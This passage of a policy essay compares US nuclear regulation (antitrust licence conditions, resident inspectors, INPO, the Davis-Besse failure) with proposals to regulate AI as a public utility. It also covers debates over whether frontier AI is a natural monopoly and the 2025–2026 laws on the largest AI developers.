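The 1977 version let competitors take up to 10% of the capacity of the Davis-Besse and Perry units, and it also covered reactors for which the companies might apply over the next 25 years. The companies could insist on necessary safety procedures where their lines met a competitor's, but they could restrict who owned the connecting equipment only as far as reasonable safety required. This guarded against the use of safety as an excuse to exclude competitors, as AT&T had done with its protective device.

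The board viewed the accountability argument unfavourably. It said the companies' opponents had proved that the industry did not require natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, and that regulation was no substitute for antitrust law and competition. The board was itself part of a regulatory agency, and it used its power to help competitors survive.

Almost ten years later, three of the companies asked the NRC to suspend the conditions. They argued that nuclear power had turned out to be expensive, so owning a reactor could not give them an advantage. The NRC refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 1995. The court noted that the companies' power had cost more than their competitors' even before they built the reactors. They had still dominated the market, because they controlled the lines and decided who could get power from elsewhere.

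The owners' long effort to escape the conditions suggests that the conditions constrained them, though it does not prove that small utilities prospered. The case was also slow, with the final terms coming eight years after Cleveland's petition. The maker of the Hush-A-Phone had waited as long to overturn AT&T's ban. Still, the licence required the owners to accept new duties in return for permission to grow, an exchange that Julie Cohen finds missing in the technology industry.

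### The end of antitrust review

About a quarter of operating reactor licences contained antitrust conditions by 2007, according to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan on Transfer and Amendment of Antitrust License Conditions*. The NRC could enforce them with fines or by revoking the licence. But it reviewed companies when they applied to build or run a plant, and this review was much less useful once companies began to buy plants from one another. In 1999 the NRC decided, in a case about the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas, that the Atomic Energy Act neither required nor authorised an antitrust review when an operating plant changed owners. The reactor business was then starting to consolidate rapidly.

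Congress ended antitrust review for licence applications filed on or after 8 August 2005. By then the review duplicated other rules, because the federal energy regulator had ordered utilities in 1996 to open their transmission lines to competitors. Antitrust conditions on existing licences stayed in force. When the Perry plant's licence moved to another company in the same corporate group in 2005, the NRC kept the duty to carry competitors' power, even though the new owner had no power lines.

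The three utilities that had challenged the conditions in court were by then part of a single company, FirstEnergy. The conditions had governed how the utilities treated their competitors but had not stopped the utilities from merging.

### Inspectors at the plant and reviews by other companies

In the late 1970s, the NRC began stationing its own inspectors full-time at nuclear plants. These resident inspectors answer to the NRC and are probably the closest precedent for embedded evaluators, the outside safety assessors who work inside an AI developer. They can watch the work from day to day, which gives them far more information than a company's written reports would. But inspectors who see the same staff every day may come to trust them too much, so the NRC reassigns inspectors after some years.

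The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led to a second kind of supervision. Later that year, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate its own plants. Teams of INPO staff and experienced people from other nuclear companies visit a plant, watch the operators at work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and report to the plant's management. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes this as self-regulation through peer review and says that the industry gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change. INPO had only 27 members when the report was written.

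The companies had good reasons to police one another. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's insurance. By most accounts, the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. A bad evaluation can therefore raise a company's premiums and embarrass its managers in front of their peers.

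INPO keeps most of its findings confidential. Supporters argue that staff will admit mistakes more freely if their admissions don't appear in newspapers or lawsuits. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from judging whether INPO is too lenient. In 1990 two members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to examine the NRC's relationship with INPO. According to GAO (1991), they thought INPO's evaluations could give the NRC useful information if it used them properly.

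Under its agreement with INPO, even the NRC had no access to certain reports on operating experience that members shared over INPO's network, as it explained in response to a records request (NRC, 2019). INPO is a forum by Bovens's definition because it can question a company and put pressure on it. But the company answers mainly to other reactor owners, and people who live near the plant cannot see most of what the company and the other owners tell each other.

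### Davis-Besse in 2002

The NRC's best-known failure of safety supervision later occurred at the reactor at the centre of the antitrust case. Water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel through metal tubes, and if a tube cracks, the acid can leak out and corrode the surrounding steel. In 2001 the NRC wanted the plants most at risk of such cracks to inspect their tubes by 31 December.

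FirstEnergy wanted to run Davis-Besse until a maintenance shutdown planned for early 2002. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002) reported that the company told the NRC that stopping sooner could be costly and might cause power shortages in Ohio. The NRC agreed to let the plant run until 16 February. In March, inspectors found that leaking acid had nearly eaten through the six-inch steel cap on the reactor vessel, leaving little more than a thin steel lining to hold back the reactor's water at that spot.

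The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded that staff had considered what an unscheduled shutdown would cost the owner, FirstEnergy. According to the finding, which the NRC (2003) reproduced in its response, this was consistent with the agency's goal of reducing unnecessary regulatory burden. But the inspections were meant to protect public safety. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that the inspector general thought concern about FirstEnergy's finances was a large part of why staff allowed a delay of about six weeks. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticised the report.

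Regulatory capture can evidently happen without bribery or bad faith. If the inspector general was right, the staff were following an official goal that made the owner's costs a factor in a safety decision.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, the NRC's inspectors also failed to recognise the importance of the signs of leaks and corrosion they knew about, and did not pass on everything they had seen. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. It had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so it used guidance written for licence changes, which it did not always follow. GAO concluded that the decision process "lacks credibility".

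In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's condition, and paid $28 million.

On paper, this regime was far stronger than the one that governed AT&T, with an inspector on site and an agency that could close the plant. Having more electricity companies would not have revealed the corrosion, but it might have made the warning about power shortages less persuasive, because a regulator can close one plant more easily when others can replace its output. When only a few companies provide an essential service, even a regulator with full legal powers may hesitate to interrupt one of them.

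### Does competition make reactors less safe?

For decades, regulated utilities owned all the country's commercial reactors, typically one or two each, and state commissions capped their returns. In the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which created a natural experiment. Utilities sold almost half of the 103 reactors to independent producers, which had to sell their power at market prices.

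The sales greatly strengthened the incentive to keep a reactor running. If electricity sells for $50 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor brings in $1.2 million a day. An independent producer loses that money when the reactor stops, while a regulated utility could usually expect to recover its costs from customers. Many people feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. The NRC sponsored a study by Bier, Joosten and colleagues of how economic deregulation might affect nuclear safety.

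*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested that fear using difference-in-differences, a method that here compared the change in various safety measures at reactors that utilities sold with the change at reactors they kept. If, to use invented numbers, yearly incidents fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, the method would attribute a fall of two to the sales and the rest to a general trend. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

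Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, while the reactors produced more electricity. She was more cautious in an article for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), where she wrote that safety had not worsened and may have improved. She explained that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later raised several issues with her analysis in a replication study, and Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. Her work is therefore better evidence against the fear that competition would make reactors dangerous than for the claim that it made them safer.

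In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) used about 40 years of records from individual reactors and found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. In an earlier version of the paper, they valued the gain at about $2.5 billion a year and estimated that it avoided almost 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

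In the case Davis and Wolfram studied, independent producers competed to sell electricity while ownership of the reactors became more concentrated, and the three largest companies came to control a third of US nuclear capacity. Competition therefore doesn't always come with a larger number of firms. A company with many reactors can move skilled crews between them and apply what it learns at one plant to the rest. But the 10% figure covers deregulation and consolidation together, so we can't tell from it alone whether having fewer owners helped.

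The NRC applied the same rules to the reactors that utilities sold and the ones they kept. Comparing the two groups can therefore measure the effect of a change in ownership, but not the effect of the regulator. This means the findings do not show that a competitive market can replace a safety regulator. The most likely interpretation is that market incentives can improve safety where a strong regulator already sets the minimum.

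An owner who loses money during every shutdown has good reason to maintain the reactor well, but also has reason to resist a regulator who wants to stop it to look for a hidden fault. Shorter shutdowns may come from better management or from less thorough inspection, and figures for operating time don't show which. The NRC thought well of FirstEnergy's performance while acid was corroding the reactor at Davis-Besse.

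### How far the comparison reaches

Nuclear power was a mature technology by the time of these studies. Engineers understood the main ways a reactor could fail, and the NRC had decades of records on shutdowns, fires and radiation doses. Evaluators of AI models agree much less about what to measure. They also lack the continuity of a resident inspector, who returns to the same plant each day, because a new model may behave differently from the one they tested a few months earlier.

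Damage from a reactor is also easier to trace than harm from an AI model. If a reactor releases radiation, investigators know which plant it came from and who owns it, which makes fines and shared insurance workable. Someone who misuses an AI model may leave little evidence of which company made it.

A new nuclear plant takes years to build and cannot be built in secret, so the NRC always knew which companies it had to supervise. It could make a company wait for a licence with little risk that an unlicensed competitor would overtake it. Open weights allow much faster entry into AI.

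The antitrust half of the regime may carry over to AI more easily than the safety half. It is fairly easy to tell whether a utility has connected a competitor's line, and the competitor will complain if it has not. A duty to sell access to computing power or to a model on equal terms would have the same advantage, although the supplier could still obstruct competitors through quality and price, as AT&T did.

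## Proposals to regulate AI as a public utility

Public utility regulation lets one or a few firms provide an essential service under continuing public duties and supervision. A typical duty is to carry a competitor's electricity on fair terms. A group of American legal scholars wants to apply this law to AI. Their work contains the fullest legal version of the accountability argument, that the public can accept concentration if the companies have enforceable duties. The scholars also propose measures to bring in more companies, but critics doubt that these measures are compatible with utility regulation.

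### From railways and power lines to AI

Rahman's *The New Utilities* (2018), an article about finance and internet services, provided a basis for these proposals. It argued for reviving the Progressive Era idea of the public utility through three main tools. Firewalls would keep an essential service apart from businesses that might corrupt it. Public obligations would forbid discrimination and require affordable service for people the market underserves. A public option would offer customers a cheaper basic service from a state-chartered body, and it is the only one of the three tools that necessarily adds a supplier.

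The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) applied similar tools to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They use "antimonopoly" for any policy that addresses the economic, political and social drawbacks of monopolies and oligopolies, including supervising a dominant firm as well as breaking it up. They expect rules made in advance to work better than antitrust suits brought after the harm. They reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, because the basic structure of the supply chain stays the same even as the models change quickly. They add that waiting would give the companies time to entrench their economic and political power.

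*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) explains that utility law never had a mechanical test that could settle whether it covers AI. At various times the law covered blacksmiths, grain elevators and slaughterhouses as well as railways and electricity. These businesses tended to share certain features. Many other activities depended on them, and they usually sold a service, which customers cannot trade among themselves as they can a good. They also faced limited competition because of factors such as high fixed costs, the difficulty of switching suppliers, or network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it.

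A model that customers reach over the internet fits this description fairly well. Businesses build on it, and the developer can cut them off. An open-weight model fits less well, because a customer who has downloaded a copy can keep using it whatever the developer later decides.

The idea has supporters who agree on little else. Sitaraman quotes Altman's prediction that intelligence will become a utility like electricity or water, and the socialist magazine Jacobin made its own case in *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025). Public opinion is less clear. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre that Sitaraman directs, released polling on AI regulation in late 2023, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington*. That was a year after ChatGPT appeared, and opinion may have changed since. General support for regulation also would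 not show whether people prefer a supervised monopoly to competition.

### Chips, cloud, models and applications

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they asked ChatGPT for a joke about AI, they were using an application. It drew on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which needed chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. (The joke was not funny.)

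A few firms dominate important parts of chip production. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud market, according to Ramzanali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*. The model layer is more mixed. Some developers own their data, models and applications, while others only sell access to a model or host other developers' models. Applications are the most competitive layer, but most depend on the concentrated layers below.

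The scholars worry most about companies that operate at several layers. *It’s Time for the Government to Regulate AI. Here’s How*, an opinion article that makes the same case for general readers, describes a hypothetical start-up that helps people draft court documents and rents its computing power from Amazon. If Amazon decides to enter legal services, it can charge the start-up more, give it worse service or copy its ideas. Investors can foresee this and may never fund the start-up.

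By Sitaraman's criteria, cloud computing is probably the strongest candidate for utility regulation, because it is a service that many businesses use and that has high fixed costs. Chips are the weakest, since they are goods that a buyer can keep or resell. Governments influence the chip industry mainly through subsidies, and LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns against public investment in semiconductors that entrenches only the existing producers.

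### What each tool would do to the number of firms

Utility law includes some tools that accept a small number of firms and others that help new ones to enter:

| Tool | Example in AI | Effect on the number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | A cloud company must give independent developers the same terms as its own AI division | Accepts few suppliers, but protects the firms that depend on them |
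| Interoperability | A customer can move its software to another cloud or model without rebuilding it | Helps new suppliers to win customers |
| Structural separation | A cloud company may not own a model developer | Leaves each layer as concentrated as before, but removes a motive to shut out newcomers in the next |
| Price rules | A regulator caps what a developer may charge | Accepts few suppliers, and may discourage entry |
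| Control of entry | A developer needs a licence to operate | Accepts few suppliers, and may reduce them |
| Public option | The government runs its own cloud service | Adds one supplier |

American utility law usually requires a company to charge similar customers the same price for similar service. A non-discrimination rule for AI would address selective access to models, which has already occurred. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early access to a few companies, including Stripe, a payments company in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, treat this as a reason for careful oversight.

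Their model for interoperability is Open Banking, a set of rules that lets banking businesses work with one another's systems. A shared standard can make it easier for customers to switch firms, but it may instead strengthen the leading firm if that firm controls the standard.

Structural separation has its clearest precedent in banking, where the law has long kept banks out of ordinary commerce to stop them using their power over money to favour their own businesses. In AI, a rule might bar investors in frontier developers from also investing in computing power or search. Vipra and Korinek regard such a break-up as a last resort.

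Separation could also reduce competition. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that Google's own AI chips challenge Nvidia's near monopoly. Forcing Google to choose between chips and models might weaken one of the few companies able to compete in both. Newer developers have also relied on money from the big cloud companies. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. A strict ban on such investments would have removed a source of capital that helped both developers challenge Google's models.

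Price rules are difficult to apply to AI. A regulator may be unable to discover a developer's true costs, as happened with AT&T, and those costs change quickly. A cap set too high encourages the over-investment that Averch and Johnson described, while one set too low may lead the company to cut quality. In 2023, the more immediate worry was that AI companies were charging too little. Several offered chatbots for free, and Vipra and Korinek feared they might be selling below cost to gain customers before rivals could.

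Among the tools of utility law, control over who may enter the market has the clearest connection to safety rules. Sitaraman lists preventing "destructive competition" among the historical aims of utility law, and regulators traditionally did this by requiring new carriers and power companies to prove that the public needed them. None of these writers proposes that requirement for AI developers. Vipra and Korinek would consider licences that depend on safety, price and quality, but say regulators should not set the number of companies.

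### A public option for computing power

Publicly owned computing is the most ambitious proposal for adding competition. A government supercomputer could serve researchers and public agencies, and offer businesses a cheaper alternative to the big three cloud companies. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that combining publicly owned layers of the AI stack with utility-style regulation of private companies would promote innovation and prevent abuses of power.

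Governments are experimenting with public AI, but many of their programmes are less independent of private companies than a true public option would be. Economic Security Project's *Public Options* describes a study that found four models among nine governments, including those of India, Japan, the UK and the US. A government may pay companies to provide the service, coordinate a network of institutions, combine its efforts with those of private companies, or build and run a service itself. Paying a company to provide the service may widen access without adding a competitor.

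Critics doubt that public money would buy much independence or competition. *On building and funding public AI, governments must be tactical* (2026), an opinion article in The Indian Express, is particularly sceptical of government spending on frontier language models and data centres. Owning the computers does not give a country control over models, data or applications. Demand for running models also varies unpredictably, so a public data centre may be partly idle one month and run short of capacity another.

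Goldstein and Salib add that a public developer would have to compete with other developers for scarce chips and engineers, at a time when Meta was reportedly offering pay packages of $100 million. Public spending might also displace private investment. They would still favour a state-run laboratory with a specific goal that companies were unlikely to pursue. This is a good reason for a public laboratory, but it would put little pressure on the prices or conduct of private ones.

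### Why frontier models might be a natural monopoly

Whether a government should accept having only a few AI developers depends partly on the cost of having more. Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. A developer must pay for computing power, data and researchers before it can sell anything, but can then answer each extra query cheaply. It can also adapt one model to many uses, from planning holidays to checking code. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million by one estimate, and such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one.

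Suppose that training a frontier model costs $1 billion, the model is useful for one year, and running it costs 20 cents per task. Customers want 10 billion tasks that year and are equally happy with any developer's model. If several developers share the market, each must pay the full training cost:

| Developers | Training | Running | Total | Cost per task | Cost per task if customers want 100 billion tasks |
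|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $1bn | $2bn | $3bn | 30 cents | 21 cents |
| Two | $2bn | $2bn | $4bn | 40 cents | 22 cents |
| Five | $5bn | $2bn | $7bn | 70 cents | 25 cents |

In general, if *n* developers each spend *F* on training, running costs are *c* per task and customers want *Q* tasks, then:

Average cost per task = *c* + *nF*/*Q*

Each additional developer adds *F*/*Q* to the average cost, which is 10 cents in the smaller market and one cent in the larger.

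A single developer always has the lowest costs in this example, but its customers would not necessarily pay the lowest price. A monopolist whose costs are 30 cents might charge 60, while two competitors with costs of 40 cents might charge 45. Vipra and Korinek accept that a single producer could be efficient and still have too much power over its customers. A monopolist also has less reason to improve quality or protect privacy, because its customers cannot easily go elsewhere.

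Vipra and Korinek therefore recommended that governments keep the market contestable, so that a new company could realistically enter if the existing ones performed badly. Antitrust authorities would watch for exclusive contracts, acquisitions of promising start-ups and prices meant to drive out rivals. Governments would also impose standards for safety, privacy, reliability and fair access, because competition at the frontier might be too weak to secure them. Vipra and Korinek expected much stronger competition among less capable models.

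The two kinds of policy can work against each other. Compliance costs burden small companies more, and Vipra and Korinek leave it to the antitrust authorities to offset this. A price cap may create a similar problem. With a cap of 35 cents in the smaller market, one developer can cover its costs but two equal developers cannot, so the cap would limit what the monopolist can charge customers but also protect it from competition.

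*It’s Time for the Government to Regulate AI* is more accepting of monopoly than most anti-monopoly writing. It argues that because powerful models need so much computing power and data, "we might actually want monopolistic scale in some layers". It compares these layers to electricity and telephone service, where nobody expects dozens of companies to compete in one neighbourhood.

### The case that AI is not a natural monopoly

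In April 2026 Goldstein and Salib replied in the *Minnesota Law Review* that AI is not a monopoly, "natural or otherwise". They agree that training is expensive and answering a query is cheap, but they think the cost of training matters only relative to demand. By their estimates, a model that cost about $1 billion to train and perhaps $5 billion to run could bring in more than $10 billion. On those figures, training costs would not keep a well-financed competitor out.

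The last column of the table supports Goldstein and Salib. In a market of 100 billion tasks, having five developers instead of one costs only 4 cents more per task, and competition might easily save customers more than that. But this shows that a natural monopoly in AI could be mild, not that there isn't one. The larger market still meets the standard definition because one developer remains the cheapest option. Goldstein and Salib also compare a developer to a ping-pong ball factory, which may run out of capacity and leave room for another. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that needs more capacity can copy its trained model into a new data centre without training it again.

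Goldstein and Salib's more important argument concerns "fast followers", developers that stay slightly behind the frontier. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, although V3 far outperformed GPT-4. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. They reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's methods.

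Two estimates from the research group Epoch AI, both cited in the essay, help explain why it is cheap to stay slightly behind the frontier. The cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while the cost of computing power for the largest training runs doubles about every eight months. If a frontier model costs $1 billion today, the frontier model of eight months ago cost $500 million then, and a follower could match it now for $250 million. Matching the frontier model of 16 months ago would cost about $63 million.

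If both trends continued, though, the follower's costs would also double every eight months. Staying eight months behind would cost $250 million now, $500 million in eight months and $1 billion in sixteen months. Following would remain much cheaper than leading, but a small company might not be able to keep following unless its revenue grew as quickly.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that AI companies do not benefit from network effects the way social media companies do. Recent progress has come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem with a checkable answer many times and training strengthens the reasoning behind the successful attempts. This method requires well-designed problems more than large amounts of user data. Vipra and Korinek had already judged network effects fairly minor, so the two sides disagree mainly about training costs.

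Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, made a similar argument about data in 2024. Google, Meta and Amazon had collected far more user data than OpenAI, yet OpenAI released the first hugely popular chatbot. This is good evidence that user data does not decide which firm wins. It is weaker evidence about computing power, which OpenAI obtained through its partnership with Microsoft.

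Goldstein and Salib think that utility regulation would be a mistake even if AI became a natural monopoly. Experts disagree deeply about how to improve AI, and the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make expensive bets. A utility regulator would have to set quality standards or choose among companies' promises in advance. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that innovation is greatest when firms have some market power but not too much, because firms need both a reward for succeeding and a fear of being overtaken. They suggest that the best policy for now may be to do nothing about market power.

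The essay also criticizes its opponents for recommending measures to manage a monopoly alongside measures to end one. Sitaraman would presumably answer that utility law has never followed one blueprint, so a government might separate clouds from models without regulating the price of models. This largely answers the objection when the measures apply to different layers, but they still conflict within a single layer, as the 35-cent price cap illustrates.

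### Turnover at the frontier and the open-weight lag

Recent evidence partly supports both sides. The lead has changed hands. Goldstein and Salib write that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI could each plausibly claim to have had the best model at some point in the previous two or three years. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads), while its more capable successor, GPT-5, cost $1.25 when it came out in August 2025.

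This rivalry continued in September 2026. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53 points. By the end of the month, its page on Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, listed a score of 58.

But competition among companies already at the frontier does not show that new ones can easily join them. A Reuters report cited in the essay put OpenAI's February 2026 funding round at $110 billion. A company that needs to raise that much faces a much higher barrier than the $1 billion cost of a training run would suggest. A later paper, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), describes fierce competition among the leading players but also identifies economies of scale that may increase concentration.

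Newcomers do better behind the frontier. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) reports that an open-weight model from Xiaomi, a company best known for phones, scored 46.3 on the same index, by Xiaomi's own account. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 44. All three were roughly 12 to 14 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

A gap in points cannot be converted directly into months. Goldstein and Salib put the lag at about six months, but the article they cite is from November 2024. How much the lag matters also depends on the customer. Someone who wants help with routine letters can use a year-old model, whose developer will have many competitors. A company that needs the best available model to find weaknesses in its software may have only two or three suppliers.

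The evidence therefore fits Vipra and Korinek's prediction for models behind the frontier, but it does not yet show the single dominant developer that their theory might lead us to expect at the frontier. The evidence gives little support for a general cap on AI prices. There is a better case for regulating access to the strongest models, or to the cloud services that everyone needs.

Competition also would not remove every kind of private power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 where four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that they keep only 1% as profit. They describe the companies as immensely powerful, although none can charge a monopoly price. People there might still ask who could question the companies' decisions. An economist who denies that AI is a natural monopoly can therefore still accept that unchecked power is the harm.

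### The duty to serve and the need to withhold

Jacobin's case for utility regulation opens with a warning from OpenAI that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Utility law is an odd remedy for this, because it developed largely to deal with companies that supplied too little and charged too much. Sitaraman says its aims include building large-scale infrastructure, maintaining service and extending it to everyone. Someone worried about biological weapons may instead want a developer to build more slowly, suspend service and refuse some customers.

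A monopolist raises prices by selling less than would be best for society. Vipra and Korinek observe that lower output can be beneficial when the product harms people who are not customers, whether through accidents, bias or unemployment. A regulator that made an AI monopolist lower its price and serve everyone would remove this unintended protection.

Reliability can also conflict with caution. Vipra and Korinek suggest that utility-style rules could stop developers from arbitrarily withdrawing models that other businesses depend on. In their notes, they cite OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withdraw access to an early version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to spread misinformation. A safety regulator might consider that a sensible precaution even if business customers considered the service unreliable.

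Price regulation could affect how quickly developers build larger models. A cap that allowed a generous return on capital would encourage a developer to add data centres whether or not customers needed them. A tight cap would leave the developer with less to spend. Vipra and Korinek warn that an unregulated monopolist could use its high profits to develop dangerous capabilities faster.

Utility regulation has some advantages for safety. A regulator can let a company recover the cost of testing and security through its prices, so that a careful developer does not lose business to a careless one. Vipra and Korinek also suggest that frontier developers might have to invest in safety research in proportion to their risks, just as large banks must hold capital in proportion to theirs. It is much easier to check whether a company has spent the money than whether the research has worked.

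The duty to serve need not be absolute. The Communications Act of 1934 required carriers to meet reasonable requests, and an AI regulator could decide that a request for help with a biological weapon is not reasonable. A non-discrimination rule would let a developer withhold a dangerous model from everyone, or refuse every customer who failed the same published test. The difficult case is a developer that keeps a model from its competitors on safety grounds while using it in its own products. AT&T defended its protective device similarly. To judge such claims, the regulator would need staff to test models as well as staff to examine accounts.

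Goldstein and Salib support regulation to prevent biological attacks, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI, but they think antimonopoly rules are the wrong tool for it. The nuclear licences show that one agency can enforce both safety and antimonopoly duties, though it needed separate rules for each. A utility law for AI would likewise need rules on how dangerous a model must be before safety overrides the duty to serve, and on who decides.

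## Laws that bind only the largest AI developers

Lawmakers have so far asked less of AI companies than the utility scholars would. The main AI safety laws of 2025 and 2026 require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but don't regulate whom developers serve or what they charge. They require much less of smaller developers. Supporters claim that such laws increase accountability without protecting incumbents, because a start-up has few duties until it has grown large. Whether that is true depends on how the law defines a large developer and how much the added duties cost a company that crosses the threshold.

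### Regulating the company instead of the model

The fullest case for regulating companies is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office soon afterwards, wrote it with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. They argue that the usual targets of regulation, the uses of AI and the models themselves, are both poor choices. Rules on uses burden every business that adopts AI, which discourages customers, even though such rules appear to spare developers.

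Their objection to regulating models is more technical. The computing power used to train a model has become a worse guide to what it can do. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it spends more time on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below that threshold but could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

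The computing power used to train a model is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computing power that produces artificial training data. It is also unclear whether the law should cover a successor that was designed by a covered model but needs little computing power to train. States might answer these questions differently, and developers would have reason to keep their models just under the limit.

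Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. They estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers. A law that applies to the whole company can also cover risks that testing a finished model would miss, such as the theft of secret training methods or sabotage by an employee. They think the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks.

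Spending is still only a proxy for danger. A law based on it will miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes easier as the cost of matching an older frontier model falls. Companies can also argue about what counts as AI spending. A draft statute by Ball excludes some corporate overhead. It also treats a 25% voting stake as control, which makes it harder to escape the law by splitting a business in two. The advantage of using spending is that a regulator can tell from a company's accounts whether the law covers it, before anyone agrees on how to measure a model's danger.

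### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose their full set of duties on developers that train a model above a computing limit and also have high revenue. The European Union's AI Act uses computing power but not revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, comes closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's position.

| | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Outside auditor | Maximum fine |
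|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500m a year | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | None required | $1m per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Largely the same companies | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | None required | $1m, or $3m for a repeat violation |
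| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, keep it secure, report serious incidents | The Commission may appoint experts to evaluate a model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in tiers set by revenue and AI spending | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimums; report incidents | Required for the upper two tiers | $1m per violation per day; $10m for defying an emergency order |

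Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes SB 315 as closely related to the California and New York laws.

SB 53 and the European rules were both in force in December 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The European duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies in August 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

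The fines differ far more than the duties. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The European maximum for the same company is $1.5 billion.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill began as part of a 269-page draft that Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft covered frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The July bill has a more elaborate test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates three tiers, with revenue and spending measured over the previous three years:

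| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Above $50m | At least $1bn | Publish a safety framework; register; hire an auditor each year |
| Very large | Above $5bn | At least $10bn | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

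The large tier would cover a well-financed challenger long before its revenue reached $500 million a year. But a developer must pass both tests, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing would have only the basic duties. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would keep the law from gradually extending to small companies, but the official also could not impose the main duties on a small company whose model proved dangerous.

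An annual auditor would mainly check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, while the verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on its access. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last 45 days and a final order 90. The Secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding of danger.

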